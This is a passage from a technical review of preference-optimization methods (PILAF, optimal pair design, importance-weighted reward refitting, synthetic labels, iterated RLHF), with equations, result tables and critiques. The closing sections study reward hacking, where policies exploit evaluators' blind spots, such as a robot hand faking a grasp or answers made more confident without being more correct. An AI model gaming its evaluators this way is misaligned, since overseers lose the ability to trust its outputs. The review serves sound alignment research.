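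In the four-answer example, T-PILAF would include the overrated D in 64% of pairs, twice as often as ordinary policy sampling. It would include the underrated C in only about one in 6,000 pairs, because π⁻ is still based on a policy that gives C almost no probability.

### Where the approximation enters

The density formula is exact, but the Taylor step is an approximation. If the learned gap is 1 and the true gap is 1.2, the slope-corrected error is 0.19, close to the correct 0.2. If the learned gap is 4 and the true gap is −2, the slope-corrected error is about −49 instead of −6. The correction never reverses the sign of a pair's contribution, but it can give a badly misjudged pair far too much weight, which can make the combined gradient point in the wrong direction.

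Feng and colleagues bound the remaining term by a constant times the average of (z* − ẑ)², so the guarantee is strongest when the learned reward is already nearly right. If all rewards lie between −R and R, the constant grows with 1 + e^(2R). The guarantee applies to the policy that generated the pairs, so it weakens as training moves the policy away from that one.

The gradient result holds even if the reward model is misspecified, and it ties the fit to the true objective, a link that Ackermann and colleagues left open. With a misspecified model, though, some errors in the reward gaps never disappear, so the approximation error doesn't disappear either.

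A second result does assume that the model class contains the true reward. Under that assumption, T-PILAF makes the parameter estimates most precise in the directions where the true objective is most sensitive, and the loss in value shrinks in proportion to d/n for d parameters and n comparisons. The result applies as n grows with d fixed, but language models usually have far more parameters than there are comparisons. Neither theorem shows that every other sampler does worse.

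### The token-level algorithm

Z⁺ and Z⁻ are sums over all possible answers, so the practical version, PILAF, replaces both with 1. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. With probability ½, draw both answers from the current policy.
2. Otherwise, draw one answer from an approximation of π⁺ and the other from an approximation of π⁻.
3. Ask the evaluator which answer is better, and update the policy with the ordinary DPO loss.

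The approximations work one token at a time. Before choosing a token, a language model assigns each candidate a score called a logit. With h for the current policy's logits and h_ref for the reference policy's, PILAF samples from

- π⁺: softmax( (1 + β)h − βh_ref )
- π⁻: softmax( (1 − β)h + βh_ref )

At β = 0.1, the first moves a tenth of the way further from the reference, and the second moves a tenth of the way back towards it. This is another approximation, because normalizing each token separately differs from tilting the probability of the complete answer.

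Feng and colleagues justify setting Z⁺ and Z⁻ to 1 by noting that the learned reward is close to zero when β is small. In their iterative experiments, however, the average learned reward of the policy's answers, which is β times the KL divergence, was between 2.3 and 3.5. A constant shift cancels in Z⁺Z⁻, so the product depends only on how much the reward varies between answers. The product is never below 1, so the fixed coin flip never uses tilted pairs more often than it should in theory. In the four-answer example with D overrated, the theoretical share of tilted pairs would be 75%.

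A tilted answer needs forward passes through two models, so generating a pair takes three units of compute on average instead of two. Labeling costs the same as with ordinary sampling.

### PILAF's experiments

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness with 161,000 training prompts. They used the resulting model as the reference policy and set β to 0.1. In place of human evaluators, they used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model that compared two answers at a time and returned only a preference.

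They compared PILAF with ordinary policy pairs, policy-reference pairs with the optimistic loss, and the best and worst of eight policy samples. They used DPO's implicit reward to pick the best and worst, so that every method needed only one preference label per pair. In iterative DPO, they labeled a large batch before each round of training. PILAF is identical to ordinary sampling while the policy equals the reference, so they compared the methods in the second round, starting from the same first-round policy. In online DPO, they generated and labeled new pairs at every training step.

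| Training | Source of the pairs | Reward | KL divergence | Reward − β · KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Two policy samples | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Iterative | Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| Iterative | Policy and reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| Iterative | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |
| Online | Two policy samples | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Online | Best and worst of 8 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
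| Online | Policy and reference | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
| Online | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

(For online policy-reference pairs, the paper gives an objective of −8.96, but its own reward and KL figures imply −8.07.)

PILAF had the highest penalized objective in both settings. In the online runs, ordinary sampling reached almost the same reward but moved the policy much further from the reference. Best-and-worst pairs followed nearly the same reward-KL curve as PILAF but ended at a lower reward after the same number of steps, so PILAF was mainly faster. Feng and colleagues also started online training from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. With ordinary sampling, the KL divergence then rose quickly while the gains in reward shrank. PILAF eventually reached a higher reward at a much lower KL.

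In the iterative runs, PILAF reached the baselines' final reward about halfway through training, with about 40% less training time. Feng and colleagues summarize this as a reduction of over 40% in annotation and computation. But an iterative run labels its batch before training begins, so annotation falls only if fewer pairs are labeled. Even then, the computation for generating pairs would fall by only 10%, because 60% as many pairs would each take 1.5 times as much computation.

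The Skywork model both labeled the pairs and scored the final policies, so the experiments show that PILAF learned Skywork's preferences efficiently, but they don't test whether people would prefer the results. The simulated labels also follow the Bradley-Terry model that the theory assumes. The tables give one value per method, with no measure of variation between runs.

### Faster convergence with tilted pairs

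*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) uses the same cancellation to study how quickly DPO converges. The policy has a separate parameter for each answer, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training starts from the reference policy. Each update uses the exact gradient, as if developers knew the preference probability of every pair. The error for a pair of answers is the difference between their true reward gap and the gap in the policy's implicit rewards.

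With uniformly sampled pairs, the largest error after T updates is at most 0.588^T, and a three-answer example shows that uniform sampling can't converge faster than geometrically. When the sampler mixes uniform pairs with pairs tilted by the policy's implicit reward, the bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1), so the exponent roughly doubles with every update. After five updates, the two bounds are 0.07 and about 0.0000002. The mixed sampler improves the bound because its weights cancel the sigmoid's slope, so a suitable learning rate removes the whole first-order error in one step. Tilting by the true reward would lower the 0.611 to 0.5, but that isn't possible in practice.

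This speed doesn't directly mean fewer labels, because an exact gradient already contains every preference probability. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove that the mixed samplers reach an error of at most 14 times the noise level. The number of updates this takes grows with the logarithm of the inverse noise level. The sampler based on the implicit reward also has to reject some pairs with very large gaps. Shi and colleagues have no matching guarantee for uniform sampling, but they leave open whether it is worse.

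For language models, they replaced uniform sampling with sampling from the policy and again mixed logits. One answer in a tilted pair uses 1.5 times the policy's logits minus half the reference's, and the other uses half of each, a much larger shift than PILAF's at β = 0.1. They trained for three rounds on two prompt collections and repeated the later rounds with three random seeds. These are the final win rates against the reference policy on test prompts:

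| Source of the pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two reference samples | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Two policy samples | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Policy and reference | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The headline improvements of 7.4 and 5.4 percentage points compare the mixed sampler with reference samples. Switching from reference samples to policy samples accounts for 5.0 and 4.5 of those points. The remaining gain on Iterative-Prompt, 0.9 points, is smaller than the variation between seeds. A gold reward model again supplied both the labels and the win rates. The training loss used the gold model's preference probabilities instead of single yes-or-no votes, so these labels were less noisy than human ones.

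### Selecting pairs from a larger pool

PILAF changes how the policy generates answers. Optimal experimental design instead takes a pool of existing answers and decides which pairs to label, and how often. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, do this for a linear reward model before any labels are available. They represent each pair by the difference b between its answers' features. If the design labels pair b with frequency p(b), its information matrix is

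V(p) = Σ_b p(b) b bᵀ

The design uses the p that minimizes the largest value of bᵀV(p)⁻¹b over all pairs in the pool, so that no difference between two answers remains much more uncertain than the others. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimization method, finds an approximate solution.

In one of their examples, two excellent answers have similar features and a worse answer has different ones. Comparing the two excellent answers provides little information, and comparing either with the worse one provides more. The method is therefore meant for collecting data, where showing evaluators a bad answer does no harm. It ignores differences in label variance, which is reasonable because its assumptions limit every true reward gap to 2.

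Scheid and colleagues prove that, after T comparisons with d features, choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at most about d/√T in reward, up to logarithmic factors. They do not test this bound in language-model experiments. No method can improve on that rate in the worst case. The bound requires at least d² comparisons, or a million for 1,000 features, and the whole pool must be available in advance. If prompts arrive one at a time in an unfavorable order, no selection method can guarantee that the error shrinks.

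A design that estimates every reward difference well may use labels on differences that hardly affect the final policy. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) instead choose the design by its effect on the true penalized objective after DPO. They generate a large pool of answers from the reference policy and use the design to sample pairs from it. Their upper and lower bounds both depend on the design through a single information matrix, which measures how well the labels identify the parameter directions that matter for the objective. They report that their method consistently needed fewer labels than common alternatives in synthetic tests and in DPO training on IMDb and Anthropic's HH data.

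Han and colleagues designed their method for the first round, before anyone has labeled anything, whereas PILAF has an effect only once the policy has moved away from the reference. Developers could therefore use Han and colleagues' method first and PILAF afterward. But Han and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the best policy, so their method addresses a shortage of data, not misspecification. It also can select only answers that the reference policy contributed to the pool.

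### Are selected pairs better than random ones?

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against elaborate selection. It compares random pairs with active preference learning in online DPO, using the same number of labels for each. The active method first selects the prompts on which the policy's answers are most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Although researchers call the method uncertainty-based, its second step favors pairs that are easy for the current model to rank, much as best-and-worst selection does.

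The experiments covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters, three tasks and several judges, from a small reward model to GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs. For Qwen3-1.7B, the two methods did not differ significantly when a Skywork reward model was the judge, and active selection did worse when GPT-5-mini was the judge. Each cycle of selecting, labeling and updating also took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers sampled from a capable current policy are already relevant and varied enough for random pairs to work well.

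Active selection did help in some unstable runs. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with the small DeBERTa judge, random pairs lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1 between runs. Only some of the random runs collapsed. With active selection, the average drop was 0.4 points. The problem didn't show in the win rates, since policies trained against DeBERTa often won more than 90% of comparisons despite large losses in accuracy.

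The choice between random and extreme pairs may also depend on the model and data. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, treated it as a setting to tune. For newly generated answers, they tried a random pair and the best and worst of six, using a reward model to rank the answers in each case. They also tried the dataset's original answers, and chose among the options using validation results. Most of the training methods they compared did best with the original answers when those came from a stronger model, and with new answers when the originals were poor.

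They also point out a weakness of all pairwise selection. Even when both answers in a pair are better than what the policy usually produces, a pairwise loss still pushes them apart and may make one less likely. Their method avoids this by training on each answer's absolute score, but it needs a reliable reward model.

Pair selection can also affect how varied a policy's answers are. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves, for a restricted set of cases, that skewing the sampler towards answers the policy already favors makes the DPO solution concentrate more on a few answers. Showing evaluators more of the lowest-scoring answer has the opposite effect. In the paper's experiments, skewed sampling produces larger gaps between answers in a much wider range of cases than the proof covers.

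Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, so their result doesn't settle whether optimal design or PILAF would beat random pairs under the same conditions. They suggest selecting for diversity in future work, which would be closer to what Scheid and colleagues propose. Models with 70 billion or more parameters also remain untested. Selection might help even less with stronger models, but Oh and colleagues caution that larger models could behave differently.

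## Adapting the reward model without new labels

Careful selection reduces the number of labels developers need, but evaluators still have to judge every selected pair. Other methods try to make the reward model more accurate on the current policy's answers without new human labels. Importance weighting changes how much each old pair counts in the loss. Some methods instead add unlabeled answers from the current policy and replace human judgments with another signal, such as agreement among the answers or the reward model's own scores.

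### Reweighting old comparisons

Suppose the reference policy gave an answer 10% of the time and the current policy gives it 20% of the time. Counting every old example of that answer twice gives it the share it would have in a fresh sample. For a pair of answers a and b drawn from the reference policy, the importance weight is the product of two such ratios:

w(x,a,b) = [π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] · [π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)]

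Multiplying the old probability of the pair, π_ref(a|x)π_ref(b|x), by this weight gives π(a|x)π(b|x), its probability under the current policy. The average weighted loss on old pairs therefore equals the average unweighted loss on current pairs. With unlimited data, fitting to the weighted old pairs gives the same result as fitting to newly labeled pairs from the current policy. In the straight-line example, the slope would change from 1 to −1/2 once the policy was centered on 3.

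Developers can calculate the weights only if they know how likely the old policy was to give each answer in the dataset. They can compute this if a single saved model wrote all the answers, but not if people or unknown models wrote some of them. The old policy also has to give some probability to every answer the current policy can produce. Language models formally do this, but reweighting can't make up for answers missing from the dataset.

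Weighted Preference Optimization (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) weights the DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities without dividing by the old policy's. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is correct only if the old policy was equally likely to give every answer. Suppose the old policy gave answer a 90% of the time and answer b 10% of the time, while the current policy gives each half the time. The correct weights are 0.56 for a and 5 for b, but Weighted Preference Optimization gives both a weight of 0.5, so the data stay as unbalanced as before. Ackermann and colleagues tested a version that adjusts for answer length, and it did better than DPO in three tests and worse in three, although they say it consistently improved on DPO.

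### How much data the weights leave

If a few pairs have very large weights, the fit depends mostly on those pairs. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted pairs would give an average of similar precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² ≈ n / E[w²]

The approximation holds for large n because the weights average 1. Now take a feature t that follows a normal distribution with variance 1, with mean 0 under the reference policy and mean m under the current policy. The weight of one answer is exp(mt − m²/2), and the average of its square is exp(m²). The two answers in a pair are independent, so the average squared weight of a pair is exp(2m²), and therefore

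n_eff / n = exp(−2m²)

| Mean shift, m | KL divergence (nats) | Effective share of the pairs | Effective pairs out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 61% | 61,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 13.5% | 13,500 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 34 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.0000015% | fewer than 1 |

At m = 3, a single pair could dominate the fit. When several independent features shift, m² is the sum of their squared shifts. Ten features that each shift by half a standard deviation reduce the effective sample size to 0.7% of the actual size.

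In general, the effective share is 1/C_avg², where C_avg is the average coverage coefficient of the current policy relative to the reference policy. In the four-answer example with D overrated, C_avg is 65, so 100,000 pairs count as about 24. Most of the weight would go to the few pairs that compare D with itself, which provide no training signal.

Ackermann and colleagues describe the cost of weighting with a bound. If no weight exceeds W, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the weighted fit on current pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

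4W·R_n + W·C·√(2 log(2/δ)/n)

C is the largest loss on one pair. R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the available reward models can fit random labels. Without distribution shift, the same bound holds with W = 1. Both terms typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so matching that bound under a shift requires W² times as many pairs. For best-of-16 selection, W can be as high as 256, so this can require about 65,000 times as many. In the normal example, the weights have no upper limit, so the bound does not apply.

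### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues built a training method on importance weighting to fix the inconsistency they had identified in standard RLHF. In theory, the reward model needs refitting after every policy update. That would be too expensive, so their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, works in stages:

1. Sample pairs from the reference policy, label them once and fit an ordinary reward model.
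2. Train the policy by PPO on 100,000 sampled answers.
3. Compute the probability of each old pair under the new policy, and fit a new reward model to the same pairs with importance weights.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset the optimizer and PPO's value network, which predicts the expected reward, and return to step 2.

The KL reference moves because the new reward model should be more accurate near the current policy than near the original one.

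The first test of the method used a two-dimensional problem and the full weights. Ordinary PPO stopped improving early, while three stages of the corrected method came close to the best policy. In this test, the initial samples covered much of the space, so there was useful data to reweight.

For the language-model experiments, the initial policy generated 278,496 pairs of answers, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labeled them as the gold model. The same model determined how often each trained policy's answers beat the dataset's reference answers. The tests used Reddit summaries and a chatbot dataset with answers of at most 106 tokens.

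| Model and task | Standard RL | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The 6.9B model was trained with GRPO, and the others with PPO. The top row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7, 2.9 and 1.7 points, and every other row comes from a single run. A weak baseline probably exaggerates the improvement for the 2.8B model, since PPO did worse there than on the 1B model and worse than DPO, which reached 64.8%.

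The method also raised the win rate when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, from 57.0% to 70.4% after three stages. Three stages took 653 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, only about 19% longer than the 549 minutes for ordinary PPO with the same number of policy samples.

### What causes the gain?

The improvement is large for a method that uses no new labels, but importance weighting may not explain much of it. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power η = 0.001 to reduce their variance. A log-ratio of 100 nats then changes a pair's weight by only about 10%, instead of multiplying it by more than 10⁴³. They also replaced the old probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% current. This caps each weight at 10 before the exponent is applied and at 1.0023 afterward, although weights can still fall further below 1.

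Flattening the weights avoids losing data by removing nearly all of the correction. In the normal example, raising the weights to the power 0.001 has the same effect as moving the center of the training data from 0 to 0.001m. For a policy centered on 3, the straight line would have a slope of 0.9985 instead of −0.5.

Ackermann and colleagues justify η = 0.001 as roughly a geometric mean of the ratios for the 106 tokens in a chatbot answer, but that would need an exponent of about 0.01, nearly ten times as large. They also tested exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 with two stages. Win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. But none of the tests used η = 0, which would refit the reward model with equal weights.

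Their ablation on Pythia 1B, with one seed per row, tests other parts of the method:

| Training | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with moving KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gives most of the gain. The two-stage method is 1.1 points better than this, which is less than the variation between seeds in the main experiment. The three-stage method is 4.2 points better, which is stronger evidence that refitting the reward model helps. This result does not show that weighting the pairs helps, because refitting changes the reward model even if every pair counts equally.

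The tilt formula suggests how refitting could help without weights. If each stage reached its optimum, the policy after m stages would be

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( (r̂₁ + … + r̂_m)/β )

The resulting policy is the original reference policy tilted by the average of the m reward models, with the penalty strength β divided by m. Moving the reference without changing the reward model would therefore have the same effect as weakening the penalty. Refitting also averages several reward models, which can cancel some of their individual errors. Coste and colleagues found that reward model ensembles reduce overoptimization, though models trained on the same pairs may share many errors. Real PPO runs stop before reaching the optimum, so the formula is only a guide.

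Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a weaker KL penalty alone could explain their result. Lowering β for ordinary PPO improved the gold score, but PPO still did not match the full method, either at its best or at the same KL divergence. They had not tuned β for their own method, which makes the comparison more convincing. In a single run, the win rate also rose with further stages, from 71.7% after three to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. These findings count against a weaker penalty being the whole explanation. A run with the same stages and equal weights would show how much the weighting contributes.

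Refitting the reward model after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples did worse than refitting after every 100,000. This is also hard to explain if distribution shift is the main problem, because more frequent refitting should keep the reward model closer to the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that PPO's value network needs time to recover after each reset, and they show its error is high early in each stage.

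### Agreement among unlabeled answers

Methods that use the policy's new answers avoid the problem of answers missing from the old data. But the new answers have no labels, so each method has to assume something about which are better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) uses agreement among a policy's answers in two ways.

Their better method samples 10 answers to each prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half the answers, the highest-scoring answer in that group becomes the preferred one, and a random answer from another group becomes the rejected one. The researchers add these synthetic pairs to the human comparisons, refit the reward model and train a new policy from the original starting model.

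Using synthetic labels to adapt the reward model raised LLaMA-7B's simulated win rate on AlpacaFarm, a chatbot benchmark, from 46.8% with PPO to 50.2%. In a separate experiment with human labels and human judges, the win rate rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. The synthetic labels matched the simulated annotator's choices only 59% of the time. When the existing reward model simply chose between two sampled answers, its labels matched 56% of the time and the win rate was 48.9%, so more than half of the simulated gain was possible without using agreement among answers.

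Agreement is most useful when a prompt has one correct answer. Lang and colleagues show that their filter accepts a request for synonyms of "tenacious" but rejects a request to describe the life of Charles II, which can have different good answers. A shared answer can also be wrong. In the four-answer example, the policy optimized against the faulty reward mostly gives the flattering answer D, so D would usually be the largest group, and the new labels would rank it above better answers. The synthetic labels may also be biased toward longer answers, since preferred answers averaged 510 characters and rejected ones 449.

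Their other method assumes that two answers to the same prompt share the information that matters. It trains the reward model's internal representations to keep what the answers have in common and discard what differs. This could help the model ignore superficial wording, and the method achieved a simulated win rate of 49.1%. But a reward model has to detect differences in quality between answers to the same prompt, and this training could remove some of those differences from its representations. The human comparisons in the loss counteract this only for the differences they cover.

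Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the synthetic-pair method and got worse results. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it reached 57.1% (standard deviation 9.7 points), compared with 62.9% for PPO. It also did worse than PPO in both tests with Qwen, but slightly better on the chatbot task with Pythia. The improvement found by Lang and colleagues may therefore depend on the task and implementation.

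### Making old and new answers look alike

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) assumes that preferences will carry over if the reward model represents old and new answers similarly. Its method, DIAL, adds a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance (the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another) between the two sets of representations. While the critic learns to tell the sets apart, the language model learns to make them harder to distinguish, and a reward head learns preferences from the labeled pairs.

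They derive a bound for a reward model whose score changes by at most K per unit of distance between answers:

error on new answers ≤ error on old answers + (K/2) · Wasserstein distance

The bound has no term for a change in what evaluators prefer. If the old and new answers have similar representations but evaluators prefer opposite features in them, a reward model can have low error on the old answers and high error on the new ones. The bound therefore needs the further assumption that evaluators have similar preferences on nearby pairs, which reducing the distance between representations does not ensure.

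Most of the paper's experiments concern other kinds of transfer. Adapting a reward model from English preferences to Korean, Thai and Chinese raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, and using 10 labeled safety examples with a large unlabeled set raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. The test with a changing policy used 227 borderline requests, such as how to kill a Python process, where the model had to decide whether to help or refuse. After each pass of PPO, the researchers adapted the reward model to one new answer per prompt. Across three seeds, the policy learned faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model. Each prompt had a clear correct choice, which made the task easier than judging which of two helpful answers is better.

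Wu and Choudhury describe how DIAL can learn the wrong rule. Suppose the labeled task is to pick a vegetable out of a group of fruits, and the new task is to pick a fruit out of a group of vegetables. The model can make fruits and vegetables look alike while still following the rule "not a fruit". A similar mistake could make a policy's flattering answers look like the good answers in the old data. Because the old pairs contain equal numbers of preferred and rejected answers, matching the new answers closely to them also encourages the model to represent about half of the new answers like preferred ones, even if nearly all of them are bad.

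### Learning from the reward model's own scores

Nearly equal scores slow a policy's learning, as Razin and colleagues showed. Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, found that the gaps between scores shrink during PPO, and they developed MetaRM to widen them again. For k answers to the same prompt, they measure the gaps with

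J = (2/k²) Σ_(i<j) σ( |r̂(yᵢ) − r̂(yⱼ)| )

Each training step temporarily changes the reward model's parameters in the direction that increases J. It then computes the ordinary loss on old labeled pairs using the changed parameters, and applies the gradient of that loss to the original parameters. The aim is to learn more from the labeled pairs that also help the model tell new answers apart.

The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and repeated the procedure for several rounds. These are the win rates against the initial fine-tuned model on 100 prompts per task, with GPT-4 as the judge:

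| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 39% | 51% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% | 67% |
| 4 | 64% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | — | — | 72% |

Each decline in the last round is small enough to be chance with 100 prompts, but a decline occurred in all three tasks, and human judges found it too. Dou and colleagues compared the version from the best round with PPO, and it won 65% of the helpfulness comparisons, lost 5%, and tied the rest. They did not include a version that repeats the rounds with ordinary refitting, so part of the gain could come from additional training.

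J increases as the gap between two answers' scores widens, whichever answer scores higher, because it uses the gap's absolute value. If the reward model wrongly scores a flattering answer one point above a good one, widening the gap to two points increases J. The old labels prevent this only if they contain relevant evidence. Accuracy on old validation pairs stayed about the same, which shows that the method preserved what the reward model had learned, but not that the model ranked the new answers correctly. Wider gaps could also speed up PPO without making the reward more accurate.

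Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, use the reward model's scores even more directly. Their method, R2M, lets the reward model read the policy's hidden states, the numerical representations the policy computes as it processes an answer. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt as a preferred and a rejected answer. It then updates only the scoring head and the component that reads the hidden states, using the Bradley-Terry loss and a term that discourages nearly equal scores.

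The hidden states may contain useful information, since Huang and colleagues found that they were more alike for answers with the same preference label than for answers with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. Adding R2M to RLOO, an RL method that compares each answer's score with the average of the others, raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.3 points on Reddit summaries. Huang and colleagues also prove that the upper bound on reward error is lower when the hidden states are informative, but a lower upper bound does not guarantee that the actual error is smaller.

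The hidden states contain information about how the policy has changed, but not about whether people like the change. The synthetic labels still come from the reward model's existing ranking. In the four-answer example, the faulty model scores the flattering answer D above the ordinary answer A, although evaluators would choose A 88% of the time. If D and A are the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a group, R2M labels D as preferred, and the Bradley-Terry loss pushes D's score further above A's.

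## What retraining in rounds corrects and what it misses

Synthetic labels can repeat a reward model's mistakes because nobody checks them. In iterated RLHF, evaluators instead judge the latest policy's answers in every round. This works only if the policy's samples include the answers that the reward model misjudges, evaluators label those answers correctly, and the rounds converge on a good policy. Each condition holds only in some cases.

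*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes collecting new labels as the usual remedy for a reward model that is inaccurate on the answers the policy is moving toward. Developers still have to decide how long to train between batches of labels. Collecting labels too often wastes some of the information in each batch, while waiting too long lets the policy move to answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

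### Overrated answers come back, underrated ones disappear

In the earlier four-answer example, suppose developers label 10,000 pairs of answers from the policy optimized against a faulty reward model. If the reward model overrates D, the flattering but wrong answer, about 3,200 of the pairs compare D with another answer. Evaluators reject D in 97% of those pairs, so refitting lowers D's score, and the next policy almost never gives D.

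If the model underrates C, the excellent answer, the same batch would contain C only 0.15 times on average. Six out of seven batches would not contain it, so they would provide no evidence for raising C's score when the model is refitted, and the next policy would again rarely produce it. A batch of the same size from the reference policy would contain C about 200 times, and evaluators would prefer it in 93% of its comparisons.

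Casper and colleagues call this "auto-induced distributional shift", a term from Krueger and colleagues. Features with overestimated rewards become more common in the feedback data, where the overestimates get tested, but features with underestimated rewards disappear from it, so the underestimates can last for many rounds.

Even the correction of D may not last if developers discard old labels. Once the policy has almost stopped giving D, the next batch contains it less than once on average. A reward model trained from scratch on a batch without D has no evidence against it and could overrate it again. Keeping the earlier labels prevents this.

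For C, the simplest remedy is to keep sampling from the reference policy, which gives C 1% of the time. Drawing a tenth of each batch from it, or 2,000 answers, would include C about 20 times. But for an answer the reference policy gives once in a billion samples, developers need deliberate exploration, such as adding a bonus to the scores of answers about which the reward model is uncertain. A bonus of 3.6 points would raise C to about 1% of the policy's samples. The same bonus would raise D to about 7%, which does little harm in a labeling batch but would be a problem if users saw those answers.

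Answers that the reward model underrates are harder to recover when the policy's outputs become less varied. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which RL fine-tuning made a model's outputs less varied, and they warn that reward errors become difficult to correct once the policy stops producing alternatives. Some narrowing is desirable, since a model that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" should not answer "no" one time in ten. But if the reward model is wrong, narrowing also removes the answers that would reveal the error.

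The loss can build up if developers use each round's policy as the KL reference for the next, as Ackermann and colleagues do. At β = 0.5, a round that scores C at −3 and B at 1 divides C's odds against B by about 3,000 (e⁸). A round with the correct scores multiplies those odds by about 55 (e⁴), so it takes two correct rounds to undo one faulty round. If developers instead keep the original policy as the reference, one correct round returns C to 54% of the output.

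### Mistakes that evaluators make themselves

The true reward r* reflects what evaluators prefer, even where they are wrong about quality. Let q be the score that evaluators would give if they noticed everything relevant. The learned reward then contains two errors:

r̂ − q = (r̂ − r*) + (r* − q)

Retraining on new labels can reduce the reward model's errors in predicting the evaluators' judgments, but not the evaluators' own errors about quality, because the same evaluators provide the new labels.

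Optimization selects for both the reward model's error and the evaluators' error. Suppose that under the reference policy, quality and the two errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 0.25. Tilting the policy by exp(r̂/β) raises the average of each by its variance divided by β. At β = 0.5, quality rises by 2 points and each error by 0.5. If fresh labels then make the reward model predict evaluators' ratings perfectly, they remove only the model's error. Evaluators see an improvement of 2.5 points, of which 0.5 comes from their own error.

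In this case the policy still gets better. The outcome is much worse if people greatly overrate a bad answer. Suppose evaluators would score D at 4, so that 73% of them choose it over the excellent answer C. A reward model that predicts their judgments perfectly also scores D at 4, and the policy gives D 80% of the time. Labeling another batch confirms the score, so retraining settles on a policy with a regret of 4 points in quality.

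Careful evaluation makes a large difference even if only some evaluators notice the problem. If half of them score D at −2 and the other half at 4, D and B are equally popular. No single score for D fits all its comparisons, but fitting each comparison separately gives scores that would put D between 0.2% and 16% of the output.

Evaluators can miss important faults. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people evaluating model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In a study by Perry and colleagues (2022), people failed to notice security vulnerabilities that a coding assistant had introduced. Measuring how strongly RLHF exploits these blind spots would require evaluators to judge answers from before and after optimization, and someone to check their verdicts independently.

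The robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball shows how such exploitation can arise. Evaluators saw flat images, so a hand between the camera and the ball looked the same as a hand gripping it. Casper and colleagues give confidence as an example for language models. If the original model's confident answers are more often correct, the reward model learns to favor a confident tone, and optimization can then make answers more confident without making them more correct. The paper considers evaluators' careless mistakes fixable within RLHF, but classifies the possibility that evaluators are misled as a fundamental limitation.

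*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), proposes that policies and evaluators adapt to each other during training and often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This is one part of the survey's Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which starts from the fact that a single score must represent many qualities, so a valid proof and a convincing fabrication may receive the same reward. The survey also notes that AI judges introduce blind spots of their own. The hypothesis organizes many reported failures, but it does not predict how often a given labeling process would produce them.

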